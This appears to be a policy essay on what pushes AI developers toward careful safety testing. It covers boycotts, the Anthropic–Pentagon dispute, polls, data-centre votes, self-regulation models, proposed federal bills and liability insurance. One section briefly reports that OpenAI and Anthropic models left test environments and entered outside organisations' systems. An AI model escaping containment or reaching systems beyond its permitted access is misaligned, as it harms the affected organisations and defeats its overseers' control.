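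Lost sales probably had little to do with OpenAI's concession. The people with most reason to care were its staff and those it hoped to hire. Piper had documents, so readers did not have to take her word over the company's, and former employees could check whether OpenAI had lifted the restrictions on them. The concession also required little of OpenAI. It may still have mattered beyond the contracts, because former staff who can speak freely make the next investigation easier.

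Apple made a similar concession in 2019, after the Guardian reported that its contractors were listening to private recordings from its voice assistant, Siri. Apple apologised and began asking users to opt in before anyone reviewed their recordings. Neither company had to delay or give up a valuable product, and neither did Google in the pizza case. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether press coverage could persuade a developer to hold back its best model while a rival released one.

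### The QuitGPT boycott

A boycott is meant to make the loss of customers deliberate and visible. QuitGPT urges people to delete OpenAI's chatbot and stop paying for it. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes the campaign as youth-led. According to Resist and Unsubscribe, an allied campaign against several technology companies, QuitGPT's organisers believe that successful boycotts have been narrow and easy to join. Deleting one app is a narrow request, and it is easy to do when good alternatives exist.

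The QuitGPT boycott's complaints are mainly about politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump, and another $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against AI regulation. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports both gifts, along with QuitGPT's own count of 700,000 people who had pledged to cancel by June 2026. If the boycott discouraged such donations, it could help AI regulation indirectly, but OpenAI could end the donations without doing any more safety testing.

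A pledge is also weak evidence of a lost customer, since some signers may never have paid and others may not follow through. Even if all 700,000 left, they would be less than 0.1% of the one billion weekly users OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. OpenAI missed that target, so the true share would be somewhat larger, but still small.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A better test of whether users punish developers came in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had won a Pentagon contract the previous July on condition that the government not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts what followed. During renewal negotiations, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both limits, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February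 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign rivals. Anthropic sued, saying the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

OpenAI took over the work the next day under a deal worth up to $200 million, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). The operator of QuitGPT's Instagram account said it gained about 10,000 followers (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

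Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates of what users did, from the analytics company Sensor Tower. The table shows day-over-day changes in the United States, except for website visits, where it compares Sunday with the previous week.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
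| Daily app users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily app users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Website visits, Sunday 1 March | −17% | +6% |

On 2 March, for the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT. ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% on the Saturday, to nearly four times the previous day's number, but this doesn't show what share of users left. ChatGPT's daily app users in the United States fell over the weekend but were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall may have been routine. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so a 10% increase in Claude's users would amount to less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's.

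ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for at least two months. They were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). But these comparisons exaggerate the reaction if more people had the app than a year earlier. If twice as many people had it, for example, uninstalls would double even if users were no more likely to leave.

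Payments are better evidence of lasting change. Indagari, a company that studies card transactions, analyzed about 28 million American consumers and found that the number paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Anthropic’s Claude is gaining on ChatGPT among paying consumers* (2026) reports a spike in March after Anthropic's refusal and continued gains afterwards.

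The dispute was probably not the only cause. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* places the steepest rise in new subscribers between late January and the end of February, when the conflict was already in the news but mostly before it came to a head, and also credits new products and marketing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* notes that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement appeared in the same period. Sensor Tower's rankings also show an early rise, with Claude 124th in the App Store on 28 January and already within roughly 20 or 30 places of the top by 22 February.

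A rise in Claude's subscriptions does not by itself show that OpenAI lost any, because the new customers may not have left ChatGPT. Research summarised by the University of Maryland, using app-store data on seven AI assistants up to December 2025, found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from each other. A boycott might work differently from a product launch.

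*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card data on 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, two months after the dispute, 2.4% of consumers paid for an OpenAI product and 0.5% for an Anthropic one. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's paying customers remained a year later, and consumers increasingly saw the services as close substitutes. Customers can therefore leave easily, which makes a boycott a more credible threat. But switching rose around major model releases, and consumers were very sensitive to price, so a developer that loses customers over a scandal may be able to win them back with a better model or a discount.

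OpenAI is more exposed to such losses than Anthropic. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, compared with about 20% of Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the Pentagon deal "opportunistic and sloppy". Yet the backlash did not stop OpenAI or its rivals from doing military work. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks.

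In the two-developer game, large buyers can make care profitable by staying with a careful developer when its rival is careless. Here the largest buyer instead punished Anthropic for the limits it had set. Consumers partly offset this, but the amounts are hard to compare because Anthropic spoke of losing billions of dollars, while none of the figures on Claude's growth shows how much of it came from the dispute.

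Users also rewarded a stand on how the government may use AI, which is different from careful testing. Analysts at Fudan University argue that Anthropic uses safety as a brand, and that its two limits mainly protect Americans while leaving much foreign military and intelligence work unrestricted. They cite reports that the company helped the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. Whatever the company's motives, which are disputed, customers can see and admire a public refusal more easily than they can judge how thoroughly a developer tests. A developer may therefore gain much more reputation from a public refusal than from thorough testing.

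### What campaigns for cage-free eggs did differently

Animal welfare groups have faced a similar problem, since shoppers cannot tell by looking at an egg whether the hen lived in a cage. Over the past decade, groups such as The Humane League have relied less on persuading shoppers and more on pressing restaurant chains, supermarkets and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If a company refuses, they campaign against its brand. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch its American restaurants to cage-free eggs by 2025, and announced in 2024 that it had done so.

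Many other companies have kept their promises too. By its own count, the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that run these campaigns, found that companies had fulfilled about nine in ten of the pledges due by the end of 2022. Most American laying hens still lived in cages in 2024, but the share living outside them had risen to about 40%, from roughly one in ten in the mid-2010s. State laws, such as California's ban on selling eggs from caged hens, account for part of the increase.

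These campaigns avoid the weakest steps between an investigation and lost sales. They need a few hundred purchasing managers to act, rather than millions of shoppers. They can also make the same demand of every competitor, so a company that agrees worries less about rivals undercutting it. The demand is simple enough for an inspector to check compliance by visiting a farm.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a campaign to make banks, hospitals and government departments refuse any model that had not passed independent safety tests. A shared requirement could also overcome the bargaining problem in Tsoy's model, because the buyers together would give the developer a reason to pay for safety, which no single client could do. But experts still disagree about which tests would show that an AI model is safe, whereas "cage-free" has a clear meaning. Public ratings of developers measure mostly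 what the companies disclose. A campaign that settled for an easy test could give an unsafe model a good reputation.

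## Public concern and the prospect of regulation

Customers who dislike how a developer behaves can only stop buying from it, and few will do so over a danger to strangers. As voters, they can also elect legislators who will pass laws that bind every developer. This makes AI safer only if public concern produces a law, or at least a realistic chance of one, and developers respond by taking more care. They may prefer to spend money on defeating the law.

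### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly.

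Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the same week and includes questions about specific fears and remedies. In it, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some 47% wanted American AI companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

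Small changes in wording can shift answers like these, but Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways and found that more people were negative than positive in all five. When the research organisation Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, not opt-in polls, which anyone can join. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, it found 3%.

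Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows a single jump in the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since, through three years in which AI became far more capable and campaigners far more active.

Although the average has stayed flat, liberals and conservatives have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the levels should be read with some caution, but a change this large within one panel is harder to dismiss. The divergence is a bad sign for legislation, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100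 votes and neither party usually has that many seats.

American opinion is also unusual. In 34 of 37 countries polled by Gallup, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Most of the leading developers are American, so American voters matter most to them, but a developer that faced strict rules at home might be more welcome abroad.

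### Why popular rules can still lose votes

Legislators care about how many people want a law, but more about how many will base their vote on it. An issue's salience is how much it affects what people do and how they vote, as distinct from what they tell pollsters.

Suppose 700 out of every 1,000 voters in a district want mandatory safety tests for AI, but only one in 50 of them would change their vote over it. A legislator who backs the tests gains 14 votes. If an industry group responds with advertisements that turn 30 voters against the legislator, the legislator loses 16 votes overall by supporting a popular law. Persuading another 200 people to want the tests would add only 4 votes. But if one in ten of the original 700 cared enough to switch, the legislator would gain 70 votes and still be 40 ahead after the advertisements.

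AI was only moderately important to voters in the November 2026 congressional elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, who could name several issues as among the most important to their vote.

| Issue | Share naming it among the most important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
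| Health care | 69% |
| The war with Iran | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

A third of adults is a lot for an issue that barely featured in earlier elections. But people could name as many issues as they liked, so the figure does not measure how many would put AI first. When voters had to choose a single issue, about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The remaining three in ten were split among health care, the war, immigration, AI and everything else.

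Polls are also less informative when people rarely think about the issue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Pew's Eileen Yam said that AI is not something most people think about much. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, around a fifth of people choose it on some questions about AI's effects. Someone may first consider mandatory testing when a pollster mentions it, sincerely support it, and never think about it again.

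Widespread but shallow concern can still help a legislator who wants to act, since few voters will object. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of survey respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by ScienceBlog, sees "real potential rewards to either party" in this. Neither party has gained them yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither.

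### What raises concern, and what raises salience

Experiments show that messages can change what people worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more concerned about catastrophe and stayed just as worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This should reassure campaigners who fear that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read the headlines and did not test whether anyone later called a legislator or changed their vote.

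People may care more about AI when it raises their own bills than when they read about it in the news. In a Politico poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people said they would support a new data centre, a warehouse of computers that train and run AI models, in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. This was a series of hypothetical questions rather than a randomised experiment, so people may have been reacting to the suggestion that they ought to mind.

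Voters notice when their electricity bills go up, but no bill shows them the effects of AI safety testing. If their country narrowly avoided an AI disaster, they might never hear about it.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about whether to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, Stanciuc reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

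A ballot measure largely removes the problem of salience, because even voters who care only a little about data centres can oppose one without giving up the candidate they prefer on the economy or health care. The result probably overstates national hostility, since opponents are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already strong. But hostility is common elsewhere too. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 72% of adults said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community.

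The voters' complaints were mostly about the data centres themselves and had little to do with what AI models might do. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

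Winning candidates made similar demands. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico called for ending data centres' sales tax exemption, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged her opponent to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. Both had much else in their platforms, so their victories are weaker evidence of voters' views on data centres than the results of the local measures.

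Companies began responding to this kind of opposition well before the election. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay utilities enough to cover the cost of powering its data centres and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. Promises like this address the complaint about bills, but a company can keep them without doing any more safety testing.

The votes therefore penalised AI companies, but mostly in a way that does not encourage safety. In the two-developer game, a penalty makes care more attractive only if it falls on carelessness. A town that refuses data centres turns away a developer that tests its models for months as readily as one that skips the tests. Both have the same reason to look for another town, offer cheaper power or build abroad. If restrictions spread far enough to make computing power scarce, they could slow every developer down, which many campaigners would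 welcome. Forty local measures are unlikely to do that, although a halt across a state as large as Texas might begin to.

The votes may matter more for what politicians learn from them. Stanciuc reports that after the election Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Those subpoenas could supply some of the information that customers, courts and regulators lack if they covered internal test results, not just electricity contracts.

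### Why companies act before a law passes

Developers can respond to the mere possibility of a law. One way is anticipatory self-regulation, which is voluntary restraint meant to make a stricter law less likely or less costly. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) analyzed this strategy for industrial pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*.

The model has three stages. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Members of the public who want less pollution then decide whether to enter politics, which takes money and effort because they have to inform themselves and organise. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Companies can avoid this by cutting just enough pollution in the first stage that organising is no longer worth the effort.

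As a simplified example, suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public, and campaigning successfully for it would cost $70 million. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and gains $30 million overall. If companies voluntarily make cuts worth slightly more than $30 million, the law would add slightly less than $70 million, so the public doesn't campaign. If a new campaign group then lowers the cost of campaigning to $40 million, companies have to offer cuts worth more than $60 million to prevent a campaign. If campaigning cost more than $100 million, they would offer nothing.

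This means indirect work can succeed without producing a law. A group that drafts model bills, trains volunteers or keeps a list of sympathetic legislators makes political action easier, and companies may respond by taking more care even if no bill passes. Anyone who judged the group by the laws it had won would then conclude that it had achieved nothing.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, reasoning that people who belong to such groups are easier to organise. Releases fell more in states with more members, as the model predicts.

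The evidence fits the theory but does not rule out other explanations. A state with many conservationists may also have customers who prefer cleaner products, managers who dislike pollution or officials who enforce existing rules more strictly. An important difference from AI is that federal law had recently begun to require factories to report their toxic releases to the public, so campaigners could see roughly what companies had cut. There is no comparable public register of how hard developers search for dangerous behaviour in their models.

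### How much restraint a threat can buy

Voluntary restraint is worth more to a developer the more it reduces the chance of a costly law. Suppose a law would cost a developer $1 billion, and voluntary steps would cut its chance of passing from 40% to 25%. The developer's expected cost falls from $400 million to $250 million, so the steps save money on average if they cost less than $150 million. If the law had only a 5% chance of passing, eliminating that chance would be worth at most $50 million. So when campaigners make a law more likely, a profit-seeking developer might accept more restraint, even if the law will probably still fail.

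Competition weakens this incentive. If the same law would cost each of five developers $1 billion, the reduction in risk is worth $750 million to the five together. But a developer acting alone pays the full cost and gains only its $150 million share, so each would rather leave the work to another. This collective action problem is one reason industries set up joint bodies to write shared standards.

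The calculation also applies to other ways of making the law less likely. A developer that could cut the chance of the law from 40% to 25% with $50 million of political advertising would prefer that to spending $100 million on safety testing. Restraint is the better investment only when voters and legislators are hard to sway by other means, which gives campaigners another reason to care about salience.

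### When restraint forestalls a better law

Voluntary steps can leave the public worse off even when they prevent some harm. Suppose the law in the example would prevent $3 billion of harm, while the voluntary steps would prevent $300 million if no law passed. Without the steps, the law has a 40% chance of passing, so the expected harm prevented is $1.2 billion. With them, there is a 25% chance of the law and a 75% chance of the steps alone, so the expected harm prevented is $975 million, which is $225 million less.

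If the law were weaker and would prevent only $1 billion of harm, the voluntary steps would raise the public's expected benefit from $400 million to $475 million. With these odds, the public gains from the steps unless the law would prevent more than five times as much harm as the steps do.

Maxwell and colleagues reached a more optimistic result, finding conditions under which self-regulation leaves both companies and the public better off once savings on lobbying are counted. But their model assumes that the public knows what companies have done and stops campaigning for regulation only when it is no longer worthwhile. With AI, people may stop because a developer's promises sound better than they are. For example, a legislator might mistake a long safety document for thorough testing and abandon a good bill in exchange for very little.

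Voluntary restraint can also make a law more likely. Once leading developers run a test, they can hardly argue that it is impossible, and a developer that already pays for the test gains if a law makes its rivals pay too. California's SB 53, for instance, based legal duties on the safety frameworks that several developers were already publishing. Whether a voluntary step leads to a law or replaces one may depend on whether campaigners keep pressing for a law after companies offer the step.

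### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI models left a test environment and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. Warnings about AI escaping human control had until then relied largely on arguments and laboratory demonstrations, but these incidents affected outside organisations.

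Some legislators quickly used the example. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, cited both companies' incidents in a statement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). He called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" and backed a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies ask governments to support tools for managing the pace of automated AI development. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted in September to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing.

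The change among the companies is harder to date. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that even leaders of AI developers were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. But in June, before the incident, Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun to speak publicly about coordinated slowing. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, disputes the significance of even those statements. Its *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that Anthropic said only that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered "We're going to keep building it" when asked on CNN whether the company wanted a slowdown.

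Public opinion barely changed after the incident. Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after it, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% held that view in February, close to AP-NORC's 64% in September. This comparison between pollsters is less reliable, because Pew recorded another 16% as not sure, while the AP-NORC results leave almost no room for such an answer.

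Most people were already worried, so public opinion may have had little room to move. The incident could still have made the issue more salient to them, which none of these questions measures. Its clearest effect was to give politicians who want to regulate a concrete event to cite when opponents call the danger imaginary.

### Federal power without a federal AI law

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, but the executive branch has found ways to control releases without one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

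Developers can face strong government pressure even under a voluntary arrangement, as events in the same month showed. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

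These episodes are strong evidence that government pressure can change a developer's release decisions within days, but much weaker evidence that it makes developers careful. A penalty encourages care only if developers know which precautions would avoid it, and as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). It had also punished Anthropic in February for keeping its limits on military use. Other developers could reasonably conclude that good relations with the White House would protect them more than careful testing.

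A statute could set clearer terms. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
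- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

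The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act would fit the July incident well. All three proposals would also apply to every developer that operates in the United States, so they would avoid the problem that pressure on one company only helps its rival.

None of them is likely to become law soon. A new Congress convenes in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to start again. Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Congress can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, but this probably does him little political harm because voters care much more about the economy.

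For now, the proposals influence developers mainly as threats of future regulation. A developer that expects a law like the MONITOR Act to pass after the next presidential election has a reason to build up its testing early or to start shaping the bill.

### Leading the Future and the industry's response

Parts of the industry have funded efforts to make such laws less likely. Leading the Future is a network built around a super PAC, an organisation that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025, backed by more than $100 million, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, whose donation has drawn objections from the company's staff.

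The network supports candidates of both parties who favour the industry and opposes those it regards as holding AI back. It began in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, and presented their network as a response. By their own account, pressure for regulation helped provoke an organised campaign against it. Companies facing a costly law would probably have fought it anyway, but earlier and louder campaigning for regulation may have led opponents to start spending sooner.

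Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC with which it shares a strategist, Vlasto, and a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Defeats like these can influence legislators who were never targets. If a group can afford to attack ten members of Congress and a hundred are considering sponsoring a bill, each of the hundred has to weigh the risk of being attacked.

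For the same reason, the number of its favoured candidates who win is a poor measure of such a group's power. It can improve its record by backing people who were going to win anyway, and its greatest success may be that nobody dares to introduce a bill it opposes. Defeating a candidate also does not determine what the winner will do. Adam Schiff, who won the California seat after Fairshake attacked Porter, is now the sponsor of the MONITOR Act.

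The industry has also lost when it had powerful allies. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives had passed as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. The moratorium failed even though public salience was low, perhaps because state politicians had their own reasons to defend their power to legislate.

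OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted with the political climate. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important. By 2025, according to ControlAI, the company was warning that regulation would weaken America's advantage over China and was asking the federal government to override state rules. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had drawn scrutiny from Washington, OpenAI endorsed state legislation in Illinois.

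ControlAI regards this as a deliberate effort to please several audiences without committing to anything. In August 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen made a related complaint, accusing AI companies of warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, 2026). Anticipatory self-regulation could explain OpenAI's conduct without anyone there having been insincere. A company gains most by opposing a law outright when none looks likely to pass, but once some law looks likely, it gains more by supporting a version it can accept.

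On either reading, public pressure changed what OpenAI was willing to endorse. Whether that made anyone safer depends on the details of the bills. One of the Illinois bills that OpenAI supported would largely have shielded the company from liability.

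## Liability, insurance and investors

The prospect of a lawsuit is a cost to a developer even before anyone gets hurt, so protection from liability is worth money. Insurers and investors can also price a risk in advance, insurers by charging premiums and investors by paying less for shares. This can work even if the developer doesn't care about safety, but someone must be able to estimate the risk, and the developer must be unable to avoid paying for it.

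### What a possible lawsuit costs

The cost to a developer of a possible lawsuit is roughly

expected payout = chance of harm × chance that a court holds it responsible × damages it can pay

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and a $60 million testing programme would remove the danger. The expected damage is $200 million, so society gains far more from the tests than they cost. If a court would certainly hold the developer liable, and the developer could pay in full, its expected payout is also $200 million and it has good reason to run the tests. If victims have only a 50% chance of winning, the expected payout falls to $100 million, which is still more than the tests cost. But if the developer also has only $5 billion to lose, the expected payout falls to $25 million, and the developer saves $35 million on average by skipping the tests.

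Victims of an AI accident could easily have a less than one in two chance of winning compensation. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may have to show that the model made a difference, that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that the criminals' own choices do not excuse the developer. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's records. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that when many AI agents interact, it may be impossible to tell which of them caused the harm. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation. The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress to extend developers' liability, has not passed.

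Liability works better when the harm is easy to trace. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors could identify the files, and copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so Anthropic's responsibility and the likely size of the bill were fairly clear. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement gives developers a reason to buy books rather than pirate them, but it does not teach them to test for dangerous behaviour.

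### Could a large developer escape paying?

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to compensate its victims. Scholars have often treated this as the main reason liability would fail to restrain AI developers, as Trout did in earlier work. To test this, he asked which developers could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company.

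Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay damages after a disaster, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because their survival would depend on whether investors then put in more money. Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's biggest problem.

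Anthropic's financial position has since become much stronger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so it could pay $20 billion without raising money. However, $20 billion is the most insurers will cover, not an estimate of what the worst accident would cost. A trillion-dollar disaster would still bankrupt Anthropic, and the victims might have to compete for what was left with suppliers of computing power, to whom Anthropic has promised roughly $800 billion.

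Trout thinks other pressures matter more than liability. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. A start-up that is losing money is more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than because of a rare lawsuit, so its managers worry about the rivals. Each developer also pays the full cost of safety research whose results its competitors can copy. The company that builds a powerful system first may also be the one that most underestimated the danger.

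### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Insurance might correct some of these problems, but its first effect is to make them worse, because a developer that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance makes the developer safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

The simplest way to change a developer's incentives is through its insurance premium. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion claim. An insurer that covers the whole claim has to charge at least $100 million a year. If a $30 million testing programme would halve the risk, and the insurer can verify that the developer runs it properly, the premium can fall by $50 million, which is $20 million more than the tests cost. The developer's managers may not take a one-in-a-hundred accident seriously, but they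 have to pay the premium every year. If the insurer can't tell good tests from bad ones, it charges $100 million either way, and the developer saves $30 million by not testing.

Insurers therefore try to find out what their customers are doing. They inspect premises, refuse cover to companies that ignore safety standards, make customers bear part of each loss, and reject claims from those who break the policy's terms. American car insurers also jointly fund a research institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings, and insurers lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. Three large insurers with most of the market could agree to fund such research far more easily than millions of drivers could.

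The American nuclear industry is the closest precedent for AI. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. Owners must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspectors' findings affect their premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but a federal regulator that could revoke licences backed it. The liability insurance that plants held before the accident did not prevent the meltdown.

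Insurers have failed in other industries too, by cutting their own losses without reducing the harm. Some studies found that they mainly coached employers on avoiding discrimination lawsuits, and that after cyberattacks they hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. Trout argues that clear and strict liability makes such tactics less rewarding. He also expects insurers to try harder to prevent harm when a single claim could be enormous, because they cannot afford to learn from a series of accidents. Insurers have less room to reduce everyday product faults, since customers already punish developers for many of these faults.

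Trout recommends that the government require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes that harm outsiders, preferably through one specialised mutual insurer. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owns. The mutual could inspect all its members and fund safety research without the risk that a rival insurer would copy it. In the two-developer game, the mutual would work like a penalty for carelessness that falls on both developers at once.

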